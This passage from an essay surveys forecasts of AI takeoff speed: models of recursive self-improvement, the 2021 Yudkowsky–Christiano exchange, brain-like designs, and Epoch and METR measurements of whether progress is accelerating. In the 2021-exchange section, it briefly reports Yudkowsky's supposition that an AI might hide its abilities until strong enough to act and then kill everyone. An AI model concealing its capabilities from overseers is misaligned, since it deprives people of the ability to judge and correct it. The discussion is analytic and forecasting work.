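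Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent an explosion. One of them, diminishing returns, is already part of r, but the calculation leaves out the other three. One of those three is a shortage of compute for experiments or of data for training. Synthetic data eases the data shortage mainly in fields where a computer can check the answers. Computers can check some answers in AI research, whereas biologists often have to wait for slow laboratory results.

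Another friction is tasks that are hard to automate with AI. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes this, but they have no data on which tasks would remain hard to automate. The last friction is processes that take time, especially training runs. Companies could improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it, or train more efficiently, but nobody knows how much either method would help.

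### The time around the loop

With an exponent above 1, the equation makes A infinite by a definite date. Ord argues that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real feedback happens in rounds. When a microphone picks up its own speaker 30 metres away, the volume climbs in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to travel that distance each time. In AI, a round of improving the software tools around a model might take seconds, a round of improving its main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades.

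Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. After any finite number of rounds, A is still finite, however much each round adds. So A can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, which means that the sum

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

must be finite, where T₁ is the length of the first round, T₂ of the second, and so on. Rounds that halve in length each time meet this condition. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. The generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough.

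Whether A reaches infinity depends surprisingly little on the size of the improvements. If the rounds shrink fast enough, A can reach infinity even when each round adds the same amount. If every round takes three months, A stays finite on every date, however large the improvements are. For example, if the first round doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256, A outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord had found only a narrow range of such cases in the continuous equations. Once he includes the rounds, this kind of growth becomes the normal result whenever the growth per round keeps rising.

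He thinks there is probably a minimum generation time. If so, progress might begin at its present exponential pace, accelerate as AI shortens each round, and then settle into a much faster exponential until it approaches some limit. The rate would change only in the middle phase, so someone who started measuring after it would see a steady trend.

This doesn't rule out very fast progress. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, a decade of progress would still happen every year. Ord's result also means that estimates of r above 1 over a few years are evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the loop.

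### Two conditions instead of one

Jones's equation represents research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

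Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. It defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. With compute and human researchers held fixed, an explosion happens only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

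The first of these failures is a moving version of Amdahl's law. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, L human researchers can achieve at most

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0, this is exactly Amdahl's limit, a tenfold speed-up when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times. In both cases it keeps rising as α approaches 1. People always keep some of the work in this model, and progress can still explode, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough.

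Each condition is met only if its own returns exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been improving about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. These rates give efficiency returns of 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). The estimate for capability returns is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

The capability estimate rests on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli looks at how long people take on METR's tasks and assumes that AI research has a similar mix of short and long tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and scores, and choosing a research direction may be hard for AI for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes. If so, capability returns could be much lower than 3.45.

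Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from across the published evidence. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49 percent of them. Only capability did in 37 percent, only efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges of values reflect noisy and conflicting data. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

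The model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so its 49 percent figure applies only if experiments aren't the limit. It also can't represent fully automated research. It treats AI that beats the best humans at a task as only more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, a possibility that is prominent in the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*. Better judgment would still be a familiar cause, since human researchers already choose between promising and unpromising ideas, but a model that treats it as more efficient labour could badly underestimate its effect.

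### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in compute or human labour. By their rough estimates, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so the returns to research effort are about 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of that size has to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

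Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate the actual figure at around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms produces only about one and a half times as much research, and the loop fades. They add that the figure has been rising and could cross the threshold in the near future. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, especially since people are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up.

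Crossing the threshold might also produce only what they call a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law again, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the training compute, training can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so early acceleration could come from easy but limited gains like these. While they lasted, these gains would be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

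AI could become excellent at making models more efficient but remain limited at other work by a lack of data. AI research would then speed up enormously while world output, Christiano's measure of takeoff, hardly changed.

### Do experiments need ever more compute?

The shortage of compute for experiments is probably the most serious of the frictions. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and an explosion driven by software alone gets no extra compute. Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome depends on whether labour can replace compute. If it can, for instance because better researchers choose their experiments more carefully, the threshold is still λ greater than β. If it can't, compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

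Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper compared with researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. For each 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent. Any figure above 1 means compute and researchers can replace each other fairly well, so this result favours an explosion.

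Their other version of the model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models, and counts how many a company can afford. Leading models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, but the companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. That suggests they couldn't replace experiments with people. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

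The data can't really settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio was constant. If it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The first version also has a problem, because taking the size of training runs into account made a very large difference to the result, when it should have made none if that version were correct.

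More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the leading models effectively bigger by the same proportion, so a company can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could reliably predict a large model's behaviour from a test a thousand times smaller, they could run a thousand times as many useful tests. That would be a one-time gain, so researchers would have to keep getting better at these predictions to keep the loop accelerating.

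There is some evidence that small experiments could stand in for large ones. Researchers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and Chan and colleagues think more research might well improve these predictions. However, some of the most important improvements barely show up in small tests. The Transformer gives large gains in models trained with a lot of compute but relatively small gains in models trained with little, so a laboratory that tested only tiny models might have missed it. If small tests keep overlooking improvements like this, the pace of progress would still depend on how quickly companies add compute, even if AI took over all of the research.

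Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test this more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, perhaps with AI systems supplying the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

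## Views that expect a new kind of cause

People in the last four rows of the table think that today's methods won't produce superintelligence, however much compute and research effort companies add. Most of them think it will take an insight nobody has had yet. Some expect the world to change within days of that insight, and others expect decades of further research.

### A core of general intelligence

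Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence has a core of fairly compact mechanisms that work on almost any subject once they are all in place. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. The same brains could later design nuclear power stations, though no early human benefited from understanding neutrons. Evolution also didn't have to add much, since people and chimpanzees are genetically very similar. He concludes that for some possible mind designs, a small change improves ability across a very wide range of subjects.

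In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares two evolutionary steps, from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human. Each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first didn't change much, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. On the same scale, the equivalent step in AI's history would take about a year, though Alexander admits that the comparison is very forced.

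Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "sharp left turn" for the equivalent moment in AI, when a system's abilities begin to generalise far beyond anything its developers trained it to do.

Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't need a new kind of cause. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron sets off an average of k new ones, so the number of neutrons is multiplied by kⁿ after n generations. After 10,000 generations, it falls to about 1/22,000 of the original number if k is 0.999 and grows to about 22,000 times that number if k is 1.001. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the two could be extremely close together, as 0.999 and 1.001 are, and behave completely differently.

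This is the same threshold as the one in the fourth row, where progress accelerates if the returns to research effort exceed 1. The speed of growth also depends on how long a generation takes. Neutrons can go through 10,000 generations very quickly, but AI systems would take almost 200 years even at one generation a week. An AI feedback loop would have to exceed the threshold by a wide margin, or have extremely short generations, to grow as suddenly as the chain reaction in a bomb. The case for a new cause therefore has to rest mainly on the comparison with apes.

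### The 2021 exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this on the chat platform Discord in September 2021. Christiano expected AI to become useful in many fields in small steps. At some point it would double the speed of AI research as a whole, and the next doublings might take six months and then three. He thought that if a system could explode in a day, a system that could explode in a month must have existed years earlier and would have exploded first.

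Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep most earlier AI from having much economic effect. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it. He also thought an AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act, and that the decisive system might be an odd prototype, developed while most of the industry's money went to other systems.

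Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought history supported his view. Yudkowsky's examples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the atomic bomb and Bitcoin. He said nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano cited chess programs, ships, computers and world output, all of which had improved fairly steadily.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky saw a clear break in the trend. Christiano thought individual programmers had set the earlier records and a large laboratory had then spent far more on the problem. He didn't expect similar jumps in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that companies were investing billions in software when a fairly small team built AlphaGo, but hardly any of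 it in systems like AlphaGo.

Christiano's explanation is better than a list of examples because it predicts that jumps should happen where few people have been trying. It implies that a jump is less likely in language models, which now get most of the money, but it doesn't rule one out in a neglected approach.

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, but he and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a topic. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would start out earning less than $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually, reaching at most about $320 million after five years. By spring 2026, Anthropic alone, whose products include coding agents, had annualized revenue more than ninety times that. Christiano's guess was probably much too low, but he was right that coding assistants would improve gradually and that people would use them heavily before any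 intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap in two, so neither outcome could count against his view.

Yudkowsky was more definite about investment. Christiano described a future in which AI companies' soaring valuations would pay for trillions of dollars of research, with a massive expansion of chip manufacturing. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his model. The industry hasn't got that far, but it is much closer to Christiano's picture, with around $1 trillion of spending on chips and data centres expected in 2027.

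Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on one bet. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit for this, since both had thought it unlikely. The result shows that progress was faster than expected, but it doesn't show that intelligence has a core.

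### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano answers the argument from apes by saying that evolution steadily improves the traits it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly. Chimpanzees gain very little from being better at science or technology, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at both but that evolution didn't select for. Alexander compares this to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but only because of the strange oversight. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they should find such improvements early.

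AI Impacts infers that somebody who deliberately aimed for human-like success could probably make something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was human-like but a bit worse. It also questions whether individual humans are so much more intelligent than other apes, since much of our success may come from language, which lets people share what they discover.

This second doubt seems particularly strong. People had roughly modern brains for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone invented writing, so most of the progress from handaxes to spaceships came from accumulated knowledge. Language models start with a lot of that knowledge because developers train them on human writing. If culture caused the human leap, AI has already had much of the benefit.

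Yudkowsky conceded that progress might look different when people are aiming for generality, but he objected that a difference between evolution and AI development doesn't show that AI will improve smoothly. He is right, and Christiano needs separate evidence for smooth progress, such as the history of other technologies. Yudkowsky also needs separate evidence for a jump if the ape comparison can't supply it. Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the comparison shouldn't count for very much.

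The comparison does still show that a single design can learn an enormous range of subjects without evolution preparing it for each one.

### A brain-like design

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects large language models (LLMs) never to reach superintelligence, whatever companies add to them. He thinks somebody will instead discover a learning algorithm more like the brain's. His evidence that one exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks is more or less a single algorithm that learns from scratch. The cortex has around 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in our rather small genome.

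Byrnes uses the example of robots to contrast his view with two others. Economists expect people to do the research needed to make AI work in robots, while people who believe in LLMs expect future AI to do it. Byrnes thinks the research won't be needed. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within a few hours, and he thinks an AI of the right design could do the same.

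His estimates are extreme even for this debate. He thinks training the new design would take about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, and that one gaming graphics chip might be enough. Once the design did anything impressive, it would need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of work to become superintelligent, compared with the millions he reads the *AI 2027* scenario as requiring. He expects this to take two years at most, and it might happen within a single training run. In 2025 he guessed that the design was 5 to 25 years away.

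None of this depends on AI improving itself. People in the fourth row mostly expect AI to be hard to improve and to get harder, but they expect the effort put into improving it to grow faster than the difficulty. Byrnes expects AI to be easy to improve once researchers have the right design.

He thinks this because LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early on but gives them less to learn from once they approach the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would be more like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would have to learn from scratch, so for most of its development it would be worse than an LLM and few people would care about it. By the time it could do original work, the hard part of developing it would be over.

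One objection is that somebody should already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes answers that nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and that mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps in technology are rare. So even if intelligence is simple, that isn't enough to make a jump likely.

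A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that a new design would still arrive gradually. Its early versions would be inefficient, and somebody would run them on huge clusters long before anyone could run a good version on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, which would make the change smoother. The commenter points out that LLMs took years to develop, even though they too have a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain.

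AlphaZero doesn't entirely support Byrnes either. The commenter estimates that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, gained 2 to 4 standard deviations, on the scale of human Go players, for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. The commenter expects AI that matches top human experts to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much.

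Byrnes replies that progress can be smooth only if something is slow, and he can't see what that would be. For example, if adding compute is an easy way to improve, developers will do it early, and something else must be holding them back. The commenter answers that making the algorithm as efficient as the brain would itself be slow, since the first version might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain.

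Existing data centres could contribute to either a gradual or a sudden takeoff. If companies back the new method early, they can run an inefficient version on a giant cluster, and everyone will get some warning. If they ignore it until it almost works, the same cluster could take it from mediocre to superhuman very quickly. The success of LLMs gives them a reason to ignore it. But even LLMs took about five years to get from their beginnings to GPT-4, by Byrnes's own account. He thinks a brain-like design would avoid the delays of building data centres and training experts. That is possible, but there is no precedent for something this fast.

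Byrnes's forecast first belongs in the sixth row of the table, where a new principle breaks the trend and research still needs people. This covers the short period when people are developing the new design. After that, the forecast belongs in the last row.

### New designs that arrive slowly

Other people agree that LLMs lack something essential, but don't expect a sudden change. Yann LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may well use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but won't be an LLM. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said he expected gradual progress over at least a decade, and rejected the idea that somebody will find a secret, switch on a machine and have human-level AI. Gary Marcus, another critic of LLMs, expects human-level AI to combine deep learning with something else.

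*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that AI research would still have to solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It argues that LLMs have made no progress on any of them and that nobody can say when researchers will solve them.

LeCun and Byrnes would interpret a lot of evidence the same way, although the usual division into two camps separates them. It puts LeCun with Christiano, because neither expects a sudden leap, and Byrnes with Yudkowsky. If progress in LLMs stopped tomorrow, neither LeCun nor Byrnes would be surprised or think that human-level AI was further away. They would disagree about what came next if a small laboratory announced a new system that learned as efficiently as a child. Byrnes might expect superintelligence within two years, while LeCun would presumably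 expect a lot more work.

Part of this disagreement is about how many pieces are missing. If there are six, researchers might find them years apart and get a partial benefit from each. If the lack of one mechanism causes all six problems, finding it could solve them together. Progress could still be sudden with six separate pieces, because a system that needs all of them might be nearly useless with five.

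LeCun also fits less clearly than Byrnes among those who expect a new kind of cause. Researchers have replaced one design with another many times, so the search for better designs is a familiar cause. He belongs in the lower half of the table only if the next design has to work in a way that has no example in today's research.

People often conclude from the need for a new design that human-level AI must be far off. Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. In its usual form, the chance of still waiting after t more years is

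T / (T + t)

Nine years had passed since the transformer, so Alexander puts the chance of another equally important advance at 50 percent within nine years and 25 percent within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the equivalent periods are 16 years and about five. Alexander thinks most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and developers would already have the computers for the next advance.

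This is a useful answer to anyone who thinks a new paradigm won't arrive in their lifetime. But Lindy's law is a very rough guide, and it estimates the wait for the next big advance, which might not be the one human-level AI needs. If human-level AI needs several advances, each depending on the one before, the wait would be longer.

### A succession of stalled paradigms

The two rows that combine a new kind of cause with a steady state have few supporters, because hardly anybody proposes a new principle of intelligence that would leave AI unable to do research.

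One of these rows could describe a series of paradigms that each stall. Suppose a method works well for ten years and then stops improving. Human researchers find another, which also stalls after ten years, and no method ever produces a system that can find the next one. Progress would come from new causes, and people would still have to find them.

AI's past was a bit like this. Expert systems stalled in the late 1980s, and neural networks later succeeded by learning from data. Progress slowed in between, so this history fits the sixth row, where the rate changes, better than the fifth.

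Alexander's forecast is closer to a constant rate. He thinks companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already know about, and progress to then continue from where it left off. That would combine a new cause with an unbroken trend. But he also expects AI to help with research more and more, so his forecast leads to the seventh row, where AI takes over, rather than the fifth.

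It is therefore easier to find historical examples for the steady rows than forecasts. To make a forecast that fits these rows indefinitely, someone has to believe that every future paradigm will also stall before AI can do the research. LeCun doesn't believe this, since he expects human-level AI eventually. His view could fit the steady rows for decades, but not indefinitely.

### Hanson's growth modes

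Hanson bases his case for a large acceleration on economic history, which he divides into growth modes, each with a fairly constant rate. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry more than 60 times faster. Another change of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

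Whether farming and industry were new causes depends on how closely you look. Foragers already gathered seeds and looked after useful plants, and the plants grew in the same way before and after farming. The arrangement changed when people planted crops on purpose, stored the food and lived close together, which let them support more people and share more ideas. In geological terms, this new arrangement looks like a configurational cause.

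Industry is a better candidate for a new kind of cause. People had burned coal for centuries, but almost nothing before the steam engine turned heat into steady motion. Still, sustained growth also depended on people inventing, copying and trading, as they always had. Both revolutions therefore seem better described as old causes in new arrangements, with some new machinery in the second.

Present trends may not continue even if their causes stay the same. Someone who assumed in 1700 that the economy would keep doubling every thousand years would have been badly wrong, even though the causes of growth were mostly familiar.

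Christiano reads the same history as one accelerating curve, rather than as Hanson's long steady modes with switches between them. If more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people, growth will accelerate without any change of cause. The estimates of ancient output are probably too rough to show which reading is right.

Hanson expected the next mode to begin with uploads, computer copies of human brains. Uploads would think like people, but companies could copy them by the million. That is another familiar cause in a new arrangement, so his forecast fits best in the fourth row, where AI takes over research and speeds it up. Alexander notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes this version of the forecast less likely.

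### Evidence other than trends

A view that discounts present trends needs other evidence, and Yudkowsky and Byrnes mainly offer human evolution and the brain. The brain is good evidence that a very different design can be intelligent, which supports their case for a different kind of cause. It is much weaker evidence that the rate of AI progress will change suddenly, because it doesn't show how long researchers would take to turn a poor imitation into a good one.

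These views also have to explain the success of LLMs. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that the training methods behind GPT-3 produced shallow patterns that worked where data was plentiful but didn't generalise much further. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an account in which a staff member who wasn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that simple prompts like this can hide the human expertise that goes into choosing problems, training models and checking solutions.

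Genewein and colleagues list other recent results, including AI translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. They also report that AI found and drafted patches for almost a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. It is hard to call all these results shallow, unless shallow patterns are enough for a lot of difficult intellectual work.

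Byrnes (2026) gives a more careful defence in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, arguing that LLMs take in the knowledge people have built up over centuries and that reinforcement learning then changes them only a little. A small change can still have a big effect. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time has a one in 10²⁰ chance of solving it. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model will solve the problem more than a third of the time, without having learned any step it couldn't already do.

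He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of about 72 hours. In the summer of 2026, thinking mainly of an AI result in geometry, he wrote that mathematicians could understand the recent AI results using ideas they already had. He thought LLMs had produced nothing comparable to the 200 years of work that created modern number theory.

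This may well be a real difference between LLMs and people, but it matters less for takeoff than Byrnes suggests. A system that only recombines human ideas could still speed up AI research enormously, if most research also consists of recombining ideas. Byrnes thinks LLMs will always lack a certain ability to figure things out, especially over long periods, but admits he finds it hard to turn this into concrete predictions.

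His clearest test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. But an AI could fail this test for legal or commercial reasons, and it could transform research long before passing.

Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training, might give an earlier answer. A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that any system that can gain new knowledge and skills is continuing to learn, whatever method it uses. The commenter also cites several promising results with LLMs, including a February 2026 method from the company Sakana that instantly updates a model from a document. People who think LLMs lack this ability would need to say how much more a model must learn this way before they change their minds.

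The Riemann proof supports Byrnes's point that a problem can go unsolved for a very long time and then be solved. But he had grouped LLMs with code editors and search engines as helpful tools for human researchers, and an LLM solved the problem he had chosen as his example. If LLMs can do that, they might also discover the brain-like algorithm he expects people to find. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care, because he worries about what happens after the discovery. It would matter a lot for a forecast, though, because the new kind of cause would come out of automated research, and its date would depend on the trends in compute and AI ability that he thinks are a poor guide.

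## Has the pace of progress changed?

Byrnes gives little weight to trends in today's AI, but most other forecasters start from them, so a lasting change in those trends would matter to nearly everyone else in the debate. By most public measures, progress sped up in 2024. It is harder to tell whether it has sped up again since, or will keep speeding up.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, the coding test that allows only five attempts. It fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from slowest growth to fastest. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

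| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each improve steadily, at different rates |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | The pace changes at most once, on a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
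| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | The pace rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score reaches infinity on a definite date |

The time horizon is already a logarithm here, so a straight line means steady doubling.

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For METR's series, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the end of the data. It also left out individual models to see whether one unusual release had determined which curve predicted best. It ran all these tests on four versions of the data, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

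Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. On any single measure, though, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

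Two straight lines mean that the pace changed once, when reasoning models arrived, and has been steady since, while a curve that keeps bending means that the pace keeps changing. The test unfairly favored the two lines, because Epoch AI already knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves, and nobody forecasting in January 2024 could have drawn the second line.

The size of the change depends on the comparison. In a simple comparison of progress before and after a date, Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The much larger figure of two to three times comes from comparing two types of model, some of which companies released at around the same time. The before-and-after analysis also put the change on Epoch AI's own index in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The dates are too rough to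 show whether reinforcement learning or longer thinking mattered more.

On WeirdML, a single straight line, which implies a constant pace, made the best predictions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can immediately reward a model for a right answer. It may take months to find out whether a model's choice of research direction was good. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

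### METR's time horizons

METR's record goes back to 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time depends on the start date used for the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
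| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting dates, which is consistent with accelerating progress. But switching to the new tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The models hadn't changed, so part of the measured pace depends on the choice of tasks.

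Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, for example, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same.

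An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would distort the measured rate of progress. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but couldn't test this. If METR did, its times for the long tasks understate how long an ordinary expert would need, and recent progress has been faster than the chart shows.

The scale is also uneven in the middle. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

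The best models crossed this easy stretch around when progress accelerated. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023 and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025. Some of the speed-up in 2024 could therefore come from the scale. The scale probably doesn't explain all of it, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which works out to a doubling every 3.7 months.

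### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it had few of the second kind left. Long tasks are hard to make, since somebody has to design a project that takes days or weeks and can still be scored. METR then has to find experts willing to do it so that it knows how long it takes. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the times for the rest.

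In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster who works at METR, reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with a central estimate of about 12. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or roughly two years of progress at the old pace. Small decisions in the analysis also started to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, and those of older models by less.

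METR's November update added much longer tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note that this progress is difficult to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

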